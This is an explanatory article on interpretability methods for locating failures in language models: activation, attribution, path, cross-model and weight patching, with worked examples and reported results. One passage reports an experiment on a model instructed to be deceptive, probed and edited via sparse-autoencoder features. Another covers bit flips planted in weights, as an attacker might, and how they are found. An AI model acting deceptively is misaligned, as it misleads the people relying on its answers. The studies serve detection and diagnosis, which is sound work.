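# Using weaker models and targeted interventions to locate failures inside larger neural networks

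## What does it mean to locate a failure by intervening?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. When it gives a wrong answer, the answer seldom shows where the computation failed. Researchers can look for the failure by changing part of the computation, letting the rest run as usual, and checking whether the answer changes. They call the change an intervention, and an intervention that corrects a wrong answer is a repair. Interventional diagnosis means inferring from such trials where a computation fails. An intervention can use material from a second model that scores worse on the task than the first, though evidence on this approach is recent and still thin.

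### How a language model computes an answer

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. Qwen3-4B, a small open model that Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) used in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, has 36 layers, and each of its hidden states has 2,560 numbers.

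A layer has two kinds of parts. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. The feed-forward block, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update for token $i$ at layer $l$ as

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

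where $h$ is the hidden state, $a$ the output of the attention heads and $f$ the output of the MLP block. Each layer adds to the running sum, so information from an early layer can survive to the last one. There the model converts the hidden state of the latest token into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

A decoding program picks one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model's earlier output is therefore part of its input at every step. If it writes "7 × 8 = 54", that error is in the input for every later token, though the model may still write a correction.

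In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) collected 20 reasoning traces on ten hard mathematics problems from a 14-billion-parameter model with 48 layers. The traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. With one hidden state per token at each layer, a trace of average length involves about 200,000 hidden states, so checking them one by one is rarely practical.

### Observing against intervening

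Looking for a hidden state that differs between right and wrong answers is not enough to locate a failure, as a network small enough to check by hand shows. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that adds three digits $i$, $j$ and $k$ using three internal units. Only unit 2, which computes the full sum, affects the output. Suppose we damage the network by setting the weight that carries $k$ into unit 2 to zero. For the digits 2, 3 and 4, the network then looks like this.

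| Unit | Computes | Value | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | i + j | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | i + j (before the damage: i + j + k) | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | k | 4 | 0 |

The network outputs 5, but the right answer is 9. Setting unit 2 to 9 corrects the output. Setting unit 3 to 0 or 100 leaves the output at 5, because the network multiplies that unit's value by zero. Someone who only observed the network might well conclude that the fault is in unit 3, because its value, 4 in this case, equals the shortfall for every possible input.

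Unit 3 tracks the error because both depend on the third digit, which makes that digit a confounder. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort questions using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Observation is enough to tell whether A correlates with B, but finding out whether changing A changes B requires an intervention. It is harder still to tell whether changing A would have changed B for a particular input, because the answer also depends on what is held fixed. They compared 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them, and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. They call this a pilot study, and a verb like "encodes" may just be conventional wording in the field.

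Something like unit 3 does turn up in real models. Goel and her or his colleagues are a case in point.

One experiment used arithmetic problems of two to four steps and replaced one of the written steps with a wrong one. A linear probe, a small classifier that learns to read a property from hidden states, distinguished corrupted problems from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model variants. AUROC here is the chance that the probe ranks a random corrupted example above a random clean one, and 0.5 is guessing. Among the corrupted problems, the probe scored only 0.47 to 0.53 at separating those that ended in a wrong answer from those where the model still reached the right one.

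Goel and colleagues also intervened by having the model regenerate the step before the probe fired. This cut the share of corrupted traces on which the probe fired from 96–100% to 32–39%, without a matching gain in correct answers. They read this as evidence that the probe's signal is not necessarily the immediate cause of the errors. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the models solved only 23–31% of the clean problems and the planted error lowered their accuracy by 4 to 8 points. Even fully undoing its effect would have added few correct answers. The experiment also changed the text without directly editing the probed direction in the hidden states.

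In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) changed the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open Google model, while it judged factual statements under instructions to be deceptive. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits a hidden state into many separate features, to remove chosen features. Some features were both weighted heavily by a truth probe and influential on the model's output. Removing 16 of these shared features flipped 13% of the True/False answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. On held-out data, the gap between shared and probe-only features shrank to 12.2% against 8.5%, so the ordering is better supported than the size of the gap. The flips also did not repair the model's answers. In one test, 86 answers changed from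 True to False and 4 from False to True, and accuracy did not rise.

A state can also affect a model's output without being easy to decode. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that swapping some middle-layer states in vision models that count objects changed the count, although probes could read little about the count from those states. An intervention that has no effect is informative only if the tool works. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes a steering experiment that failed its own check of the apparatus, and draws no causal conclusion from it in either direction.

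### Activations, weights and written reasoning

There are three places to intervene in a language model, including its activations and its weights. An activation is an internal value during one run. Setting unit 2 to 9 in the toy network changes an activation, which corrects that one sum but would make the next one wrong. In large models, the new value usually comes from another run, a method called activation patching. Restoring the missing connection changes a weight, which corrects every sum at once. Changing a weight is risky because it also acts on inputs that the model handled correctly before.

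The third place to intervene is the reasoning text, though the toy network produces none. An experimenter can delete, rewrite or insert a line, then let the model continue. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), for example, cuts the reasoning just before a step that the model has flagged as wrong and regenerates the rest. The inserted passage, or text patch, can also come from a weaker model.

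Written reasoning is "inside" the network only in the sense that the network produces it between the question and the final answer, and anyone can read it. Editing it is an imprecise way to change the hidden states, because each new token adds a hidden state at every layer and all later tokens can draw on those states. A text edit that repairs an answer therefore points to a position in the text but doesn't show which layer or head was at fault.

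### The models and the measurements

The target model is the one whose failure is under study. A weaker model is one that scores lower than the target on the task; it need not have fewer parameters. In *Woodpecker Distillation*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 as the target and Gemma-3-4B-IT as the weaker model. Both have roughly four billion parameters, but on 1,763 mathematics problems the target scored 53.4% and the weaker model 36.8%. They also tried Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 in the same role. It is larger than the target, but they give no score for it alone, so its weakness is an assumption. The same weights can also differ in strength depending on how they are run. Goel and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B solved 29.1% of the clean problems in its standard mode and 12.8% with extended reasoning on.

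A prefix is the part of the reasoning that the experimenter keeps. If the experimenter cuts a 1,000-token trace after token 200, the first 200 tokens are the prefix. The continuation success rate is the share of continuations sampled from that prefix that reach a correct answer. Bogdan and colleagues sampled 100 continuations at each sentence. If 37 of them are correct, the rate is 37%, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. A move from 37% to 41% between two sentences may therefore be noise.

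The verifier is the person or program that decides whether an answer is correct. It usually checks only the final answer, so a trace with two errors that cancel out passes. Wrong answers can also pass if the verifier tolerates small differences. Goel and colleagues accept answers within 1% of the truth, so 201 passes when the correct answer is 200. One of their planted errors adds 1, so some small errors that reached the final answer may have counted as successes.

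Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. If the model gives "7" a probability of 0.6 and "8" a probability of 0.4, greedy decoding writes "7" every time, whereas sampling writes "8" in four runs out of ten. To use that variety, researchers report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The standard estimator comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). For a problem with $n$ samples of which $c$ are correct, it is

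$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over all problems. With 10 samples, 2 of them correct, and k = 3, this gives 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53, although a single try succeeds only 20% of the time. The formula assumes that the samples are independent draws from the model, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses. A large k is generous: a model that is right once in twenty tries has a 56% chance of at least one success in sixteen.

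### Whether it fails, where a change helps, where it began

Whether a model fails on a problem depends on the decoding method. Wang and colleagues selected problems that their target model got wrong under greedy decoding. When they let the model continue sixteen times from a prefix of its own reasoning, without help from any other model, it solved 24.2% of those problems at least once. To show that an intervention repaired a failure, researchers must show that it does better than this kind of baseline.

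Where a change repairs the failure is a separate question, and interventions answer it directly. A repair site is a place where such a change works. Wang and colleagues define a "reasoning bug" in terms of repair, as a failure that inserting a short passage can turn into a success, and they state that this definition does not require finding a wrong token or step.

The origin of a failure is the place where the unmodified computation first goes wrong, which may not be the repair site. In the damaged adder, raising unit 3's output weight from 0 to 1 also corrects every sum, although that weight was never damaged. The origin is certain in that network because the damage was deliberate, just as Goel and colleagues know the origin of the errors they planted. With an ordinary failure, an investigator can check written reasoning line by line against the rules of arithmetic, but has no comparable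 rules for checking hidden states.

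## How does activation patching find the parts a result depends on?

An investigator who has no rules for checking hidden states can still compare a run that goes wrong with a similar run that goes right. If copying an activation from one run into the other changes the answer, that activation probably carries something the answer depends on.

### Three runs and a score

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs of the same model.

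1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and a program stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads "The Colosseum is in". The prompt is perfectly sensible, and "corrupted" only means that the expected answer has changed from "Paris" to "Rome".
3. In the patched run, the model reads "The Colosseum is in" again, but at one chosen place, such as the output of one attention head, the program overwrites the activation with the stored one. All later layers compute as usual from the altered value.

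The stored activation can also come from a different model, which raises problems of its own.

To measure the effect, researchers usually look at logits, the scores that a model gives to each token before it converts them into probabilities. The logit difference here is the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome". Suppose it is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The normalised effect is then

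$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{2 - (-1)}{3 - (-1)} = 0.75$$

so this patch closes three quarters of the gap. A patch with no effect scores 0 and a full restoration scores 1. In terms of probability, the model starts out finding "Paris" about 20 times as likely as "Rome". The corrupted prompt reduces that ratio to about 0.4, and the patch brings it back to about 7. Researchers repeat the third run for every head or layer they care about and average over many pairs of prompts.

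The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) vary the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds where the model handles the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation finds where it tracks the language. With a pair like "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching can find the parts that treat the two people differently, but not the parts that recognise a sentence about a political leader, because those do the same thing in both runs. A component with no measured effect may therefore still be very important to the answer.

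### Sufficient or necessary

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, copying an activation from the corrupted run into the clean one. This tests whether the activation is necessary, because if it is, the model should stop giving the right answer. Patching from the clean run into the corrupted one instead tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the right answer.

The two tests can give different results for the same component. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with a small circuit in which parts A and B feed part C, which produces the answer.

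| How C works | Clean A copied into the corrupted run | Corrupted A copied into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No change, because B is still corrupted | The answer breaks |
| C needs either A or B | The answer comes back | No change, because B is still clean |

Patching only clean activations into the corrupted run will miss A and B in the first circuit, and patching only in the other direction will miss them in the second. Real models contain both kinds of circuit, including backup heads that take over when another head fails.

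A component can also be "sufficient" to restore a result without producing it alone, as another of their made-up circuits shows. The circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". If random words replace both "Nobel" and "Peace", restoring the neuron alone brings "Prize" back, because the neuron's stored value already includes the head's contribution. Restoring the head alone has no effect.

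A successful patch from the clean run into the corrupted run shows that the needed information was present at that place in the clean run. The model may have computed it there or anywhere earlier, so the fault behind a failure may lie well before the place where the patch works.

### What to put in place of an activation

Researchers don't always have a suitable second prompt, so some overwrite activations with other values. Li and Janson (2024) note in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* that there is no consensus on which value to use. The common choices follow.

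| Replacement | Where it comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Zero has no special meaning for the model |
| Mean | The average activation over a dataset | The average may match no real input |
| Noise | A run with random noise added to the input | Results depend heavily on the amount of noise |
| Resampled | The same activation on another real input | It only shows what differs between the two inputs |

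A unit might always take a value between 80 and 100, with later layers responding only to whether it is above 90. Setting it to zero gives those layers a number they have never received, and the model may produce nonsense. The experimenter would see a large effect and correctly conclude that the unit is important, but would learn little about what it does. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites a similar argument by Chan and colleagues that replacing activations with zeros or means takes a model too far from activations it could produce. Resampled values avoid this problem for each individual activation, though even a natural value can be inconsistent with the rest of the run it is inserted into.

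### Following a single path

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of it, so it doesn't show how its effect reached the answer. Part A might influence the output only through part B. Or A might influence the output directly, while B takes A's output as input and strengthens or weakens the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching A and B one at a time doesn't distinguish between these cases.

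Path patching separates A's direct effect on the output from its effect through B by sending the change to only one recipient. The program gives the output the patched value of A, while B still receives the original value. If the answer still changes, A has a direct connection to the output. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review, credits Kevin Wang and colleagues with showing the method's use on GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues with extending it to any number of paths.

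A model has far more connections than parts, so testing every connection takes more computation. *Beyond Patching* (2026) puts the number of connections in GPT-2 Small at around 10,000, and testing each one takes a separate forward pass (a full run of the model on the prompt). GPT-2 Small has only a little over 100 million parameters, and the same search quickly becomes impractical in much larger modern models.

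### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates the result of every patch without carrying any of them out. Write $M(a)$ for the metric, such as the logit difference, as a function of the activation $a$ at one place, with the rest of the corrupted run held fixed. The true effect of a patch is

$$\Delta = M(a_{\text{clean}}) - M(a_{\text{corrupted}})$$

If $M$ is close to a straight line between the two values, its slope at the corrupted value is enough to predict where it ends up:

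$$M(a_{\text{clean}}) \approx M(a_{\text{corrupted}}) + (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \nabla_a M(a_{\text{corrupted}})$$

Subtracting $M(a_{\text{corrupted}})$ from both sides gives the estimate:

$$\Delta \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \nabla_a M(a_{\text{corrupted}})$$

The gradient $\nabla_a M$ gives the rate at which the metric changes with each number in the activation. A single backward pass, the same operation that training uses, computes it for every activation in the model at once. Two forward passes and one backward pass are therefore enough to estimate the effect of every patch. Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, the post that introduced the method, compares the compute needed for GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 25 heads. Patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes, while the estimate takes about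 as much compute as four, or roughly 30,000 times less. Nanda admits that the comparison is a bit unfair, since a sensible researcher would patch whole layers first and split up only the ones that matter.

The estimate is inaccurate when the metric curves. Suppose $M(a) = a^2$, with a corrupted value of 1 and a clean value of 3. The slope at 1 is 2 and the activation changes by 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4, but the true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. If the corrupted value were 0, the slope and the estimate would both be 0, but the true effect would be 9.

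Nanda found that the method worked well for the outputs of attention heads in GPT-2 Small, but badly for whole hidden states and for the first MLP block. Large replacements take the model further from the point where the slope was measured. He recommends the method for generating hypotheses, and worries more about important parts with low scores than about unimportant parts with high ones. That seems right, because a researcher who checks the highest-scoring parts with real patches will find out which ones are unimportant, but will never check the important parts with low scores.

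Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching's estimates with exact patching on 14 combinations of model and task, using models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. This error ran from 7% to 69%. It was at least 42% on all five factual-recall tasks, and between 15% and 22% on the five tests where the model had to pick the right name out of a sentence.

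In GPT-2, exact patching ranked one head 7th, but attribution patching ranked it 27th and estimated its effect at less than a quarter of the true size. A researcher who confirmed only the top 20 heads from attribution patching would have missed it.

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the patch, and correct for it by adding the next term of the approximation, which accounts for curvature. In the $a^2$ example this term is 4, so adding it gives exactly 8. The correction moved the low-ranked head up to 12th place. They also divide the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate to get a warning score. This score would be 1 in the example and was 1.32 for that head. On the 410-million-parameter model Pythia-410M, flagging scores above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, though only 36% of the flagged estimates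 were that bad.

The correction sometimes helps little and can even increase the error. On one name task with Pythia-410M, a single correction step raised the error from 22% to 47%, while five smaller steps lowered it to 18%. On factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, an open Meta model, even five steps only lowered the error from 53% to 49%. According to the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), researchers currently tend to rank connections using scores that take little compute to calculate, then confirm the top ones with actual interventions.

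### Factual recall, and how much the settings matter

In the best-known use of patching, Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for where a model retrieves a fact, such as the city a landmark is in (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, 2022). They called their method causal tracing. As Zhang and Nanda describe it, the method adds random noise to the input vectors of the words that name the subject, so that the model no longer gives the right answer, and then restores clean activations to see which ones bring the answer back. Restoring activations had the largest effect in the MLP blocks of the early-to-middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues proposed that the model recalls facts there, but this doesn't settle whether it is also the best place to edit them.

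Zhang and Nanda reran this kind of experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts. They saw a clear peak around layer 16 when they added noise to the subject, but the peak was no longer prominent when they replaced the subject with a similar one, as in the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum pair. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement.

The original experiment also restored several neighbouring layers at once. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring the layers one at a time and adding up the effects. For groups of three, five and ten layers, restoring them together gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum. Restoring single layers showed only a weak peak. The layers may do something together that none does alone. If so, the effect belongs to the whole group, and a plot that assigns it to the middle layer is misleading.

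They don't say that the noise results are wrong. On some arithmetic problems with another model, replacing tokens gave the sharper peak. Their doubts about noise come from indirect object identification (IOI), the name task many of these studies share. The model reads "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 Small has heads that attend to the right name and copy it. On clean prompts, these heads gave the right name 0.58 of their attention on average. After noise, they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Swapping a name in the prompt made them attend to the other name but left the mechanism intact.

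The kind of corruption affected how much patching could repair. Restoring the heads that direct the name-copying heads gave a normalised effect of 1.04, a full recovery, after a name was swapped, but only 0.49 after noise was added. The noise seems to have both removed the information and damaged the parts of the model that use it. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative, and the largest models they tested had 6 billion parameters.

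The choice of metric also affects which parts patching finds. GPT-2 Small has some heads that push the model away from the right name. With a swapped name, the model gave the original right answer a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Patching one of these heads lowered it by 0.022, which fell short of the detection threshold of two standard deviations from the mean. The logit difference did detect the head. Probabilities can also exaggerate an effect. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

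The logit difference, which both papers prefer, also has a weakness. In the Paris example, suppose a patch damages the model so badly that it scores "Paris" and "Rome" equally. The logit difference is then 0, and the normalised effect is (0 + 1) / 4 = 0.25. The patch appears to have restored a quarter of the behaviour, even though the model no longer favours either city. Looking at the two logits separately would reveal this. Counting right and wrong answers is an even cruder measure. If several heads each contribute a little, patching any one of them may not change the answer, or the one that happens to cross the threshold may appear solely responsible.

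### What benchmarks of localisation methods have found

Researchers needed a common test because there were so many settings to choose from, and *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides one. In its first part, a method ranks the connections in a model by their importance for a task. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked connections, replaces the values on the rest with values from a second prompt, and measures how closely the model still behaves like the original. It repeats this with different shares of the connections kept, from 0.1% to all of them. The score is the average distance from the full model's behaviour, so 0 is perfect, and a random ranking gets about 0.7.

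Some of the results:

| Method | GPT-2 Small, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | Llama-3.1 8B, harder science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | Too slow to run |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching averaged over several steps | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

The method in the last row takes the gradient at several points between the two inputs, which reduces the error caused by curvature. It performed best on average across the benchmark.

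Exact patching did surprisingly poorly on Qwen, given that the other methods approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because exact patching is so slow. They also point out that it tests connections one at a time, and the effect of removing many together may not equal the sum of the separate effects. For example, in the circuit where C needs either A or B, removing one of them does nothing, but removing both stops C. Accurate measurements of single patches can therefore still give a poor account of which parts the model depends on.

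Mueller and colleagues also compared replacement values. On GPT-2 Small, attribution patching scored 0.03 with values from a second prompt and 0.29 with averages, where lower is better. They acknowledge that this comparison isn't quite fair, because the benchmark tests with values from a second prompt. On a model they trained to contain a known circuit, averages did slightly better, with a 0.78 chance of ranking a true connection above a false one, compared with 0.73 for values from a second prompt. Exact patching scored 0.28, worse than a random ranking.

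The second part of the benchmark tests methods that look for a specific concept inside a hidden state. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the raw numbers of the hidden state. For this part the researchers removed every example the model got wrong, and in general they looked for tasks the models could do well. Because the benchmark is about explaining correct behaviour, it doesn't measure how well these methods find the cause of a mistake.

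Activation patching takes extra work when the behaviour is less clear-cut. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studies anchoring, the pull of an earlier suggestion on a later answer, which has no obvious pair of right and wrong tokens. The researchers had to define a metric and check that it followed the behaviour before they could search for the behaviour's source. *Beyond Patching* adds that matched prompts are much harder to construct for natural text and for behaviour that takes several steps.

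### Italian failures repaired with English activations

Translation provides matched prompts for some real failures, because a model may answer a question correctly in one language and incorrectly in another. In *Can you map it to English?*, Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on Belebele, a set of 900 four-option reading-comprehension questions. The model got 723 right in English and 624 in Italian. They tried to repair its failures on the 148 questions it got right in English but wrong in Italian.

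They first looked for a correlation between alignment and correct answers. They counted a question as aligned if the hidden states for its Italian and English versions resembled each other more than those for mismatched texts did. Across all languages and tasks, questions that the model got right in both languages tended to be better aligned. For Italian on Belebele, the gap was 5 to 7 percentage points on each of three measures, but none of these gaps was statistically significant, so the correlation alone would have been weak evidence.

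For the patching experiment, they ran the English version of each failed question and stored the hidden state at one layer. They then ran the Italian version and replaced its hidden state at the same layer with the stored one, either at the last token of the prompt or at the one before it. They counted a question as repaired if the correct letter then had the highest logit of the four. The prompts used the same letters in every language and ended in the same format, so the last two positions matched even though the translations differed in length.

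At the last token, patches did little in the early layers. Repairs rose sharply from layer 16 and reached nearly 100% in the final layer. The final-layer result is uninformative because the model computes its answer directly from the last token's hidden state there, so the patch just swaps the Italian answer for the English one. The second-to-last token is more informative. Repairs there jumped at layer 14 and fell steeply after about layer 25, by which point the answer no longer depended on the last token reading from it.

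A hidden state from an English question might correct an answer because it carries the question's meaning, or only because it carries the correct letter, such as "B". To distinguish these explanations, Ravisankar and colleagues also patched in hidden states from unrelated English questions with the same correct letter. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends controls from unrelated states, partly because a clean activation may not fit the run that receives it.

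At layer 14 and the second-to-last token, the matching English state repaired 102 of the 148 failures (68.9%). Ravisankar and colleagues report that 61 of the 148 failures (41.2%) flipped only with the matching state. The remaining 27.7 percentage points could come from the answer letter or from disturbance alone, since a model choosing among four letters at random would be right 25% of the time.

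The 41.2% figure needs some caution. They define the measure in two ways, as the share of questions that only the matching patch repairs and as the difference between the two repair rates. These are the same only if the unrelated patch never repairs a question that the matching patch fails on. With 148 questions, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, and they picked layer 14 as an example from 32 layers and two positions, so the figure may slightly overstate the effect. Even so, these problems seem unlikely to account for such a large effect. They report similar behaviour in the other six languages they patched on this benchmark, with 109 to 257 failures in each. All the patching was on one model and on multiple-choice questions.

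Ravisankar and colleagues conclude that misalignment in the middle layers is primarily responsible for the wrong answers.

 

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that for about 61 questions the Italian run lacked something at layer 14 that the later layers could use once it was patched in. As with the neuron in the "Nobel Peace" circuit, the English state at layer 14 contains whatever the English run had computed by then, so the Italian run may have lost the missing information at layer 13, at layer 3, or when the program split the Italian words into tokens. Ravisankar and colleagues also patched only from English into the failing language, which tests whether the English state is sufficient but not whether it is necessary.

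The method also requires a successful run. Of the 276 questions the model got wrong in Italian, it also got 128 wrong in English, so those 128 had no correct run to patch from.

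## What can be learned by patching between two models?

When a model has no correct run of its own to patch from, a second model that answers correctly could supply one. In cross-model activation patching, both models run on the same prompt, and researchers copy an activation from one into the same place in the other. Since the input is identical, any difference between the two runs comes from the models' weights.

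### The same heads in two models

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced the method in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) to find out why training on arithmetic had made a model better at a task without arithmetic. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and so on) and ends with "Box F contains the". Llama-7B, a Meta model from 2023, completed 66% of 500 such prompts correctly. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, two versions of Llama-7B further trained on arithmetic, both scored 82%. Guessing among the seven objects would give 14%.

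The researchers first used path patching to find the attention heads that Llama relies on for this task, and identified 72 heads in four groups. Some heads detect where in the list Box F appeared, others carry that position to the end of the prompt, and a last group attends to that position and copies "apple". When the researchers replaced the output of all other heads with an average, Llama still scored 66%. The same 72 heads scored 73% in Goat and 72% in FLoat. Further training had apparently kept this mechanism and added to it, and the versions they found in Goat and FLoat had 175 heads each.

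Prakash and colleagues then ran Goat and Llama on the same prompts and replaced the outputs of one group of heads in Llama with Goat's. Replacing the outputs of the heads that copy the object raised Llama's accuracy to Goat's level. Replacing those of the heads that carry the position also raised it substantially, but less. The pattern was the same with FLoat.

Patching the copying heads reveals little about where Llama falls short, because their output already contains the answer. Transplanting that output from a model that has found the right box is much like transplanting the word "apple", as with the final-layer patches in the translation experiment. Patching the heads that carry the position is more informative, because a position is only an intermediate result. This patch suggests that Llama's processing was already worse before the copying step. The researchers report average accuracy,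 which doesn't show whether a patch only repaired wrong answers or also broke some right ones.

A transplant can only work if both models store information in a similar way. Prakash and colleagues point out that Goat and FLoat could have ended up with a different encoding from Llama's, even though they started from its weights. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, found large differences between related models of the same shape. They trained steering vectors, which are fixed vectors added to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour, to make models better at mathematics. They then moved these vectors into sibling models and compared the gain with that from vectors trained directly on each sibling. Of 14 transfers, 13 helped, but they gave between 5% and 94% of the gain from the sibling's own vectors, with a median of about a third. In the other transfer,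 vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse. When a transplant between two models fails, the component may be irrelevant to the task, or the models may just encode things differently.

### Moving weights instead of activations

Goat's copying heads might produce better output because training changed the heads themselves, or because they receive better input. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Weight Patching* that activation patching can't distinguish these cases, because a transplanted activation includes contributions from earlier parts of the model, as with the neuron in the "Nobel Peace" circuit.

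Suppose a base model multiplies its input by 1 and then by 3, and a trained version multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3. For the input 5, the base model outputs 15 and the trained version outputs 30.

| Copied from the trained version into the base model | Output |
|---|---|
| Result of step one (10) | 30 |
| Result of step two (30) | 30 |
| Weight of step one (2) | 30 |
| Weight of step two (3) | 15 |

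Both activation patches give 30, so both steps look responsible. Copying the weights shows that training only changed step one.

Weight Patching does this in real models. It requires a base model and a further-trained version with the same architecture. It replaces the weights of one attention head or MLP neuron in the base model with those from the trained version, then runs the base model on an unchanged prompt.

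Sun and colleagues studied how models follow instructions such as writing a whole answer in capital letters. The next token alone is weak evidence of whether a model will keep following such an instruction, so they used an internal measure. They ran the trained model with and without the instruction and averaged the difference between its hidden states at one layer to get a direction associated with the instruction. To score a component, they transplanted its weights instead of an activation and calculated the same normalised effect as in activation patching, using similarity to that direction as the metric.

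On the capitals task in Llama-3.2-3B, activation patching mostly picked out attention heads in the middle layers, while Weight Patching picked out neurons in the early layers. Disabling a few of the middle-layer heads badly damaged performance, but transplanting their weights restored little of it. Disabling the early neurons did more damage, and transplanting their weights restored much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons are more likely to carry what training added, and that the middle-layer heads collect it and pass it on.

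They also traced which neurons feed the top 20 heads from activation patching. In models of 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters, Weight Patching had also picked an average of 34% to 37% of these neurons. They take this as support for their account. Some of the overlap results from the method itself, though, because the tracing score and the estimate they use to screen neurons both combine the same weight changes with gradients of the same measure.

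Testing one component at a time can also miss changes that only work together. Suppose training had changed the two weights in the example from 1 and 3 to −2 and −3. The trained version would still output 30, but copying only one of the weights would give −30 or −15, both worse than the original 15. Sun and colleagues saw a broadly similar effect when they disabled the early neurons. Performance collapsed once they disabled a fairly small set, although no single neuron accounted for the loss.

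Testing every neuron exactly in the 13-billion-parameter model took about 20 days on three graphics cards. A gradient estimate, which works like attribution patching but on weights, took 28 seconds. It found about half of the 1,000 neurons that the exact method ranked highest in that model, and 80% of the top 1,000 in the 3-billion-parameter model.

The main results cover six types of instruction, which Sun and colleagues chose because their procedure found a usable direction for each. The directions for the other instructions in the test set were too weak. Sun and colleagues use Weight Patching to look for the weights where training stored an ability, rather than for where a failure began, and a base model that never had the ability has no broken component to find. They mention finding components that failed to learn as a possible future use.

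### Finding a planted fault

In *BitFlipScope*, Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025) deliberately damaged models so they could check each diagnosis against a known answer. They flipped single bits in the weights of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, as faulty hardware or an attacker might. Flipping the leading bit of an eight-bit weight can change its value from 5 to −123. They chose bits that would do serious damage, and one flip cut the smaller model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, from 61% to 3.2%.

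If a clean copy of the model is available, the program runs both versions on the same text and compares their hidden states layer by layer. The hidden states match until the damaged layer, apart from rounding, so the first clear difference marks that layer. The program then checks whether the difference arises in the attention or the MLP part and compares the weights there to find the flipped bit. Karamat and colleagues put faults into both parts of four layers in each model, and the method found all of them. Copying the clean weights back fully restored accuracy in every case they evaluated.

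Observation is enough to find the origin here because the two models differ by only one bit. Llama and FLoat may differ in every layer, so the first difference between their hidden states wouldn't explain why Llama loses track of a box.

Someone with a clean copy could also compare the two files directly. Karamat and colleagues argue that this requires moving too much data when models are large. But running the clean model also requires loading all its weights, unless someone saved its hidden states beforehand.

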